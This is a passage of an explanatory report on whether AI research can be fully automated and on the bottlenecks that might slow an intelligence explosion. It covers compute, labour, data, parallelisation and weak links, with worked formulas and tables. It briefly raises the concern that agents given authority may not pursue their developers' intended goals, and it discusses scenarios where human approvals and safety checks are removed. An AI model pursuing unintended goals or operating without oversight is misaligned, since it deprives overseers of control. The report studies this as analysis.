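# Bottlenecks to the full automation of AI research: compute, data, robotics and adoption by society

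## What full automation of AI research means, and what a bottleneck is

AI research is the work of improving artificial intelligence systems by finding ideas, writing code, running experiments, collecting data, and training and testing models. Companies usually call it AI research and development, or AI R&D. Since 2025 AI systems have done a growing share of this work, mostly as coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that can write, run and correct code with little help. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase by November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's systems could do the work of a research intern, meaning well-defined tasks under human direction, and gave March 2028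 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

Full automation of AI research would mean that AI does every task as well as people can, at no greater cost, and that no human step remains in practice. Nobody has achieved this, and people disagree about whether anyone will and how much it would change outside the AI companies. Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input or task so hard to replace that adding more of everything else helps little. For example, the bottleneck is computing power in a laboratory with ten thousand programmers and one computer, and the manager's time in a laboratory where one manager must approve every experiment.

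Many writers call this prospect "recursive self-improvement", but the term has too many meanings to be of much use. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared its definitions. Some people apply the term to any feedback from present models to later ones, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI that improves itself entirely on its own. Full automation refers only to who does the work, so the results could come quickly or slowly. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because ideas may become harder to find or a shortage of one input may slow the whole process.

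### One cycle of research

The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, published *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. O\*NET is a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations. Its closest entry to AI researcher is too vague to help (the first task listed is analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software"). OpenAI has used Epoch AI's scheme to sort the output of its own agents, and labels the six categories decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Any such list makes research look tidier than it is, so it helps to follow an imaginary project. A team suspects that adding mathematical proofs to a model's training text would improve the model's programming.

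Someone first has to choose this hunch over fifty others. That takes what researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Whoever allocates chips and staff must also agree. The team then writes code to prepare the proofs and train some test models, which takes thought of a more routine kind. If agents write the code, their thinking uses inference compute, the computing that runs finished models.

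The team then runs experiments, training small models with and without the proofs and comparing them. This takes experiment compute, which is the computing used to test ideas before and alongside a model's final training. Someone also has to monitor the runs, because runs crash and chips fail. The team then has to think again, to judge whether any gain is real or just noise and whether it will hold in a much larger model, which it may not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes agents that nearly solved a small AI safety problem, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

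If the answer is encouraging, the team will want far more proofs than it started with. It can buy them, pay experts to write them, or have one program generate them and another check them. Data limits this step, and so does permission where somebody else owns the text. The final training run comes next. It uses training compute and depends on a good deal of physical work, since people must build the data centre, connect the power and replace broken parts. The team then evaluates the finished model. Testing whether the model's programs run takes only computing, but other tests need people to judge the answers or a laboratory to test a prediction.

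Release mainly requires permission. Pistillo and colleagues list the approvals that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong: starting a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and loosening the oversight of agents. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still give or refuse these approvals. An approval may take an afternoon and no computing, but the cycle stops without it. Once the company deploys the new model internally, the model can write the code for the next project better than its predecessor could.

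The three kinds of compute run on much the same chips, so a company that gives more to one has less for the others. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took 90%. "Experiments" here covers all training that did not feed directly into a public product. They found no public data on what companies spend on inference for research. This spending is certainly growing, as OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

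### Automatability and automation

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatability from automation. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. It is automated when AI actually does the work. Slow adoption or regulation can keep people doing the research long after AI could do it.

The definition includes a condition on cost. A system that equalled the best researchers but cost several times their pay would show that a machine can do the work, but the work would not be automatable in this sense, though falling prices might make it so later. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices the company charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

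Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much of the work AI does. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Full automation may not require a 5 on every task, because some tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo that summarises a project's main findings, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways of informing each other.

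Progress along such a scale is uneven. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model for mathematics and online search, nine core contributors rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of task on a similar scale from 1 to 5. Experimentation and deployment reached 4, where AI plans and carries out the work within objectives people set. Design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at 2 and never rose above 3. These are nine people's impressions of a single project, so the exact levels deserve little weight. The gap between running experiments and deployments and designing the model is more informative, because any speed-up then depends on how much progress comes from each kind of work.

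Pistillo and colleagues divide the transfer of work differently, into carrying out the research, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. They count the transfer as complete only when AI has both the capability and the authority to do all three. AI can have the capability without the authority, as when a company keeps a person in charge of approvals that a machine could handle. Pistillo and colleagues fear that AI will instead be given authority before it is capable enough, since companies already delegate work to agents without being able to guarantee that the agents pursue the goals their developers intended. A company could then remove the last person from the research cycle before its AI was as good as the people it replaced.

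Evidence about what AI can do is weak evidence about how much research it has automated, and vice versa. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests with known scoring, measure what AI can do under test conditions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect automation in the real world. They propose that companies also track how researchers spend their time, and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour. If benchmark scores were high but researchers spent their time as before, that would suggest something other than capability was holding automation back.

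### Research, physical work and permission

People who discuss "full automation" often conflate three questions that could easily have different answers: whether AI research can be automated, whether physical work can be automated, and whether anyone will allow and use the automated work.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several features that make AI research an early candidate for automation: the work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, the company that automates it gains a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own workflows better than they know anyone else's. None of these features applies to laying cables or nursing the sick. A robot must cope with objects that slip and people who move, and it can practise a task a million times at software speed only if the simulation is good. Anthropic expects robotics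 to follow soon after AI that can improve itself, but offers no measurements to support this.

The border between research and physical work is also unclear. Epoch AI's list includes keeping large clusters of chips working and quickly recoverable. Read strictly, that includes the work of the technician who replaces a failed part, so full automation would require robots that can make such repairs. If the technician instead counts as a supplier, like the power company, AI could do all the research while people still maintained the data center. Claims that full automation is near generally make sense only on this looser reading.

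Permission and use raise different difficulties. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence does not let people learn a drug's effects over decades of use any sooner, or hold an election before the constitution allows. AI research could therefore run without people while most lives changed slowly. Robots and AI advisers might also spread through the economy while human researchers still directed every new model. Social limits can also restrict research directly, as when a town refuses a data centre or a government restricts a training run.

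### Substitutes, complements and a worked example

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, as with two makes of chip. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with chips and electricity. A scarce input is more likely to become a bottleneck the less other inputs can make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues name five possible bottlenecks in AI research: human labour, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute and data.

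Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ per cent. A high σ means the company can easily swap one for the other, while a σ of zero means it needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

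Now let research use labour and compute with equal weights, and set both inputs, and the output, to 1 at the start. "Labour" here includes AI agents as well as people. The usual formula is

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Compute stays at 1, and AI agents raise labour from 1 to 1,000. If the two inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and output is the average of 1,000 and 1, or about 500 times its starting level. At σ = 1, output is the geometric mean, the square root of 1,000 × 1, or about 32. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/1,000 + 1/1), which is just under 2, so research output only roughly doubles.

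| σ | Output when labour grows 1,000 times | Highest output that any amount of labour can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | about 500 | no limit |
| 1 | about 32 | no limit |
| 0.9 | about 17 | 512 |
| 0.8 | about 8 | 16 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, the fixed input caps output, no matter how much the other input grows. At σ = 0.5, the laboratory has nearly reached its cap: another thousand units of labour would change output only in the third decimal place, while doubling compute would raise output from about 2 to about 4. At σ = 0.9, however, the cap is 512 times the starting level, so a σ below 1 does not by itself rule out a large acceleration.

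σ differs from the plain elasticity, which is the percentage by which output grows when one input grows by 1%. In the example, the elasticity of output with respect to labour starts at 0.5. It stays there if σ = 1, but if σ = 0.5 it falls to about 0.001 by the time labour reaches 1,000. A company that kept adding agents in the face of such a bottleneck would find that each addition added less research than the one before.

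The example is much simpler than a real laboratory. It holds compute fixed, although companies keep buying chips. It also treats a thousand copies of an agent only as a thousand times the labour, although clever agents may find ways to learn more from each experiment. No one knows the right value of σ either. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate it for labour and experiment compute, which they judge inconclusive, and they think it unclear what form the function should take.

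Some people believe that AI research can speed itself up through software alone. They expect AI labour to compensate for shortages of people and chips well enough that better algorithms produce better AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms. Others believe that the hardest tasks set the pace, and expect this cycle to slow to the speed of whatever AI does worst or cannot get more of, such as judgement, experiments or data. Still others believe that adoption by society is the slow step, and expect capable systems to arrive well before hospitals, courts, firms and voters let them do much.

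## The view that AI research can speed itself up through software alone

People who hold this view expect automated research to accelerate AI progress even if nobody builds another chip. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Eighteen months later, twenty-two researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, built on it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Eth and Davidson are among the twenty-two, so the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one.

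"Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from the chips: algorithms, data, code, and the way a company organises its research. A company that finds a better training method can put the resulting model to work on its own research almost at once. A better chip usually takes years, because someone has to manufacture it and build a data centre to hold it. Because AI research is unusually well suited to automation, the twenty-two researchers expect AI to do most of it within a few years. They extrapolate from METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has recently doubled about every three months. If that continues, AI could complete projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They call this projection tentative and note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI can finish in hours or days.

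In the proposed loop, better AI enlarges the research workforce, which then makes better AI. Older technologies had similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips, but people did much of the work in each round and the tools sped up only the rest. As AI does more of the work, each improvement speeds up a larger share of it.

### The size of an automated workforce

The twenty-two researchers estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate starts from OpenAI's inference compute, which could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the estimate counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's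 working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The range allows for a day's work taking anywhere from a tenth as many tokens to ten times as many.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert needs no more compute to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson suggest that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect the compute needed to fall soon afterwards. The estimate also gives research all of the company's inference compute, leaving none for paying customers. Correcting for both assumptions could greatly reduce the estimate, but even 1% of its lower end is 20,000 researchers.

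### The condition for acceleration

A bigger workforce would speed research up once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes about 1.1 months, and an infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. The doublings get faster only if each needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

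The general version uses a formula from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles, because researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.

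Under full automation, the workforce itself runs on the software it improves. If an improvement halves the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the formula gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ,

and dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r, and it is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

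The twenty-two researchers work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency from software improvements alone.

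| Doubling | Length (months) | Total time (months) | Software quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times |

A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, rounded up to nine. Those nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

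The formula stops working soon after that, because the complete series adds up to about 19 months, when software quality would be infinite. The λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It implies that doubling the workforce would multiply the pace of research by about 2.6, whereas models of this kind usually cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. If λ were 0.6 and β were lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends on λ. However, the example is cautious in starting from today's pace and leaving out any jump from suddenly adding millions of researchers.

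### Simulating the explosion from start to finish

Davidson and Tom Houlden add that jump and an end point in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold while the number of chips stays the same. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or consider its legal risks.

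In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software progress initially becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They based this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. The value of r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls towards zero as software approaches the best that the chips could support. They put that limit 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system, and acknowledge that this is largely guesswork.

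They drew values at random from these ranges many times. In about 60% of the runs, software alone produced more than three years of AI progress in one year, and in about 20% it produced more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace of AI progress as a whole. They attribute half of that pace to growing compute, so three years of progress from software alone means six years' worth of software improvements at the recent rate.

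An eightfold speed-up that held steady for a year would deliver four years of progress, so the three-year result (60%) needs a large initial jump that does not fade too quickly, but no further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one (20%) would need either a much larger jump or further acceleration, with the limits of software still far away. Both percentages assume that AI has already taken over all of the research.

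### How well anyone knows r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's algorithms improved with how fast its workforce grew. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for computer chess is 0.8. The three subfields behind the 17-month example have central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the 90% credible intervals extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The data therefore favour acceleration but are far from establishing it.

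The data may also overstate r, because computing grew rapidly throughout the period and some of the improvements may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a great deal of computing in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. If researchers found such improvements only because they kept getting bigger machines, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. For this reason, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from a range of about 1 to 4 to about 0.5 to 2.

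Davidson and Houlden's estimate shows how much judgement goes into any single figure. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after a model's main training. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer explore ever larger machines, and finally to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but without the doubling for capability, the result would be below 1.

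That doubling hides a problem in the formula, which uses one number, A, for both how efficient AI is and how capable it is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates AI becoming able to do more research tasks from AI needing less computing for the tasks it can already do. For acceleration to sustain itself, the returns on both must be above 1, and high returns on one cannot make up for low returns on the other.

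Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulated cases. That share ranged from zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so measuring this rate better would do more to settle the question than measuring anything else in the model. Tadepalli leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the 49% is not an overall probability.

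Even if r is below 1, AI progress could still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give the example of r = 0.7 with a first doubling that takes one month. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this is comparable to a year of today's progress from software and hardware together, but it would start from systems already able to automate AI research.

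### Dividing research among millions of workers

The formula assumes that research can go as fast as anyone likes if enough researchers work on it at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. Two teams that write the same paper produce no more knowledge than one team would, unlike two identical factories, which produce twice as many goods as one. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. Some work also has to happen in order. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

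Each step of a training run depends on the steps before it, so adding chips allows more runs at once but does not make any one run much shorter. A million AI systems doing research would also need a million useful tasks. They would have some advantages over people, since new copies can start with everything the others have learned and can share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

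Small experiments show both the duplication and a partial remedy. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), three AI agents worked in parallel on a program for reading XML, a common data format. When the experimenters withheld the agents' separate assignments, all three wrote code for the same feature, and none improved the score. The agents overlapped similarly in both repeat runs. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with specialised roles and shared results wrote code for AI chips that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from agents working independently. Better organisation helps, but experiments this small cannot show how many agents a company could use productively at once.

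Trammell calls the tools for dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology". If it improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual argument for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI itself, the explosion comes more slowly. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but does not make it keep accelerating. Nobody knows which of these is right. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents stop helping.

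Until someone does this, the value of λ is a weak point in the 17-month example. The twenty-two researchers acknowledge that economists have tested such formulas mainly against growth of a few per cent a year. Going from thousands of researchers to 20 million is far beyond what those tests covered, and if λ fell as the number grew, r would fall too.

### The delay between rounds of research

The formula also treats improvement as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made all the AI researchers better. In practice, a new training method helps with research only after the company has trained a model with it, and a large training run can take three months or more. In the 17-month example, the third doubling of software quality already takes less than three months. A company with three-month training runs would have to make the later doublings with researchers that had not yet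 benefited from the earlier ones.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one round of the feedback loop the "generation time". If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so AI capability can't become infinite in that period. It could still grow faster than exponentially, for instance by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds have to keep getting shorter. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years.

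Eth and Davidson think training runs could get shorter as training becomes more efficient. If it became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. They therefore expect retraining to delay an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent it. Ord doubts that training time can keep shrinking. Some improvements, such as changes to the software through which a model uses its tools, take only seconds, but Ord expects them to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

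Ord is probably right that there is a minimum generation time, but hardly anyone in this debate expects infinite progress. It matters much more whether the minimum is three months or three days, and nobody has measured this. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord finds it plausible that progress will be less dramatic than the formula implies. It would accelerate while AI takes over the work from people, then settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally level off as it nears some limit. Ord thinks even this could be dangerous, because research at a constant ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

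## The view that the hardest tasks set the pace

In its simplest form, the software loop begins once AI does all of the research. Many economists focus on the period before that, when machines do most tasks and people do the rest, and they expect the human tasks to hold back everything else. The idea goes back to William Baumol, an American economist who studied the finances of the performing arts with William Bowen in the 1960s. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to perform today as it did in the nineteenth century, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they will leave for other jobs, so concerts keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

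Baumol also concluded that if an economy wants goods and services in fixed proportions, its growth comes to depend on the sector that has not improved. For example, an economy of 100 workers might want equal amounts of each, with every worker able to make one unit of either. Fifty people then work in each sector, and the economy makes 50 units of each. If machines make factory workers ten times as productive, the factories need only about 9 people. The other 41 can move to services, and output rises to about 91 units of each. If the factories needed nobody, output would reach 100 units of each, only double the original amount. Everyone would then work in services, so further growth would depend on improving productivity there.

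Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper published in 2019. They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over one task after another. They concluded that the tasks left to people might limit growth no matter how good the machines became, but that growth could be explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

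Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". A person with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not visibly change that rate. Jones thinks AI may well raise it, but only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. He expects some of AI's dangers sooner, because an AI system that is superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system.

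*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

### Weak links in the American economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure weak links, though it is a draft and its numbers may still change. In its model, the economy's output depends on many tasks, and firms use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. One task is a poor replacement for another, and the paper sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3.

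In this model, automating a task adds almost nothing to output at first. A firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker, so the switch initially saves little. The gain comes later, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. Growth therefore depends on moving more and more tasks from people to machines.

To estimate how far automation had gone, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. For private business as a whole, they put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They then calculated that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra workers and machines cannot explain) would not have happened, even with machines improving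 as fast as they did.

Jones and Tonetti call this use of ChatGPT "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had automated tasks at half the rate in ChatGPT's answers, that lower bound would drop to 0.1 points.

They have better evidence that σ is below 1. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that these are upper bounds for σ between tasks. The share of income that businesses pay for computers also fell, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though businesses had far more computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown.

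A low σ makes even perfect automation of part of the economy surprisingly modest. Suppose AI could do, without limit, every task in a sector that accounts for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, raise it by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports that the published version of Jones's essay gives a gain of 19%, even with AI replacing half of the economy's inputs. By the same formula, that gain implies a σ of about 0.2.

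Jones and Tonetti also simulated a future in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas and new ideas speed up automation. In one version, machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk, Jones showed newer results for this second version, with growth of 13% in 2040.

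So the economists' model allows an explosion, but one that takes decades because machines take over the remaining human tasks slowly. They initially automate 1.7% of those tasks a year in the first version of the model and 4% in the second. At 4% a year, the human share of tasks would take about 40 years to fall from a half to a tenth. Those rates come from whole industries, including physical work. AI research is mostly digital, so its human tasks might disappear much faster.

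### A ceiling on automated research

In 2025, Benjamin Jones extended the argument from the economy to research and development. Jones and Tonetti report that Benjamin Jones concluded that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research. He measures the automated part of research by its share of research costs. This is more informative than a count of tasks, which can be raised by splitting one task into ten.

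To see how tight the limit might be, suppose AI research consists of many equally important tasks and L researchers, who are equally good at all of them. Let r be the amount of work that goes into a task. Then

research output = (average of r^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Without AI, the researchers spread themselves evenly, so r equals L for every task, and research output is L. Now let AI take over a share α of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of each. Because σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and an infinite r raised to a negative power is zero. The automated tasks therefore drop out of the average. The researchers all move to the remaining share, 1 − α, and each of those tasks now gets L/(1 − α) of work. The formula becomes

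research output = ((1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Tadepalli derives this limit as part of a model of AI research. Dividing it by L gives the highest research output that any amount of machine labour can produce, as a multiple of what the researchers could do alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 |
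| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | about 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 | about 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

The column for 0.3 uses Jones and Tonetti's value for the whole economy, and the last column uses Tadepalli's value for AI research.

These ceilings are much higher than the gains of a few per cent from unlimited software, because the automated tasks make up a larger share of the total and because researchers can move to the tasks that AI cannot do. The GDP calculation assumed that everyone stayed in place. At α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, moving the researchers puts ten times as many people on each remaining task, which multiplies output by 10. Unlimited output from the automated tasks multiplies it by another 10.

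A high ceiling considerably weakens the bottleneck argument. The twenty-two researchers who warned of an intelligence explosion were concerned about progress becoming ten times faster. If σ is 0.5, AI could raise research output a hundredfold while people still did a tenth of the tasks. The speed-up may therefore be large even if AI cannot do a few of the tasks.

Still, a company may not get close to the ceiling. At α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, machine labour equal to 100 times the human workforce would multiply research output by about 55, and machine labour equal to 900 times the workforce would multiply it by about 92. Duplicated work would reduce the gain further. If progress rose only with the square root of research output, even reaching the hundredfold ceiling would make progress only ten times faster.

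The assumption that researchers are equally good at every task is also doubtful. A company that automates programming cannot teach all its programmers to judge which experiments are worth running. If none of them could do the remaining work, the ceiling at α = 0.9 would be 10 instead of 100 when σ is 0.5, and 2.7 instead of 27 when σ is 0.3. The true ceiling is probably between these extremes, because some programmers would learn and some already choose experiments well.

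The ceiling is lowest when the missing tasks have no good replacement and few people can do them. Research taste might be like this. But the formula gives every pair of tasks the same σ, while in real research some tasks can replace each other more easily than others. A laboratory with enough chips might make up for poor choices by running many more experiments, but it couldn't replace a missing safety approval with more programming.

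### Why the last few tasks matter most

Automating a given number of tasks raises the ceiling more when few human tasks remain. At σ = 0.5, going from 50% to 60% automation raises the ceiling from 4 to about 6. Going from 98% to 99% raises it from 2,500 to 10,000, because the researchers can concentrate on half as many tasks. Going from 99% to 100% removes the ceiling. Output then depends on how much machine labour the company has, and the argument again depends on r, the returns to research effort.

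This makes it hard to judge the speed of research from the amount of automation. Two companies might both have automated about 98% of their tasks, but if one still needs people for 1% and the other for 3%, their ceilings differ ninefold at σ = 0.5. No survey of researchers' time is accurate enough to tell the two companies apart reliably. The remaining tasks may also be ones that nobody noticed while people were doing everything, such as realising that a result looks wrong.

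If the ceiling on research output is fixed, progress can speed up for a while but eventually slows as improvements get harder to find. To keep accelerating, a company has to keep shrinking the human share. If that share falls by x per cent a year, the formula implies that the ceiling rises by about x/(1 − σ) per cent a year. At σ = 0.3, the 4% annual fall in Jones and Tonetti's faster version raises the ceiling by nearly 6% a year. If AI research instead went from 50% to 90% automation in three years, which would match the expectation that AI will soon do most of it, the ceiling would rise tenfold.

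Tadepalli's model even allows self-sustaining acceleration when AI never takes over the last task. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the human share of research tasks by μ per cent. This raises the ceiling by μ/(1 − σ) per cent. Let λ again stand for how much extra research effort speeds up progress and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ceiling then rises fast enough if

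λ × μ/(1 − σ) > β.

With λ = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and β = 1, μ must be above 1, so each doubling of AI technology must cut the human share by more than half. The share can keep falling for ever without reaching zero. Machine labour must also grow fast enough to make use of the higher ceiling. Tadepalli considers this separate condition on efficiency harder to meet.

### Whether wider automation can outrun the bottlenecks

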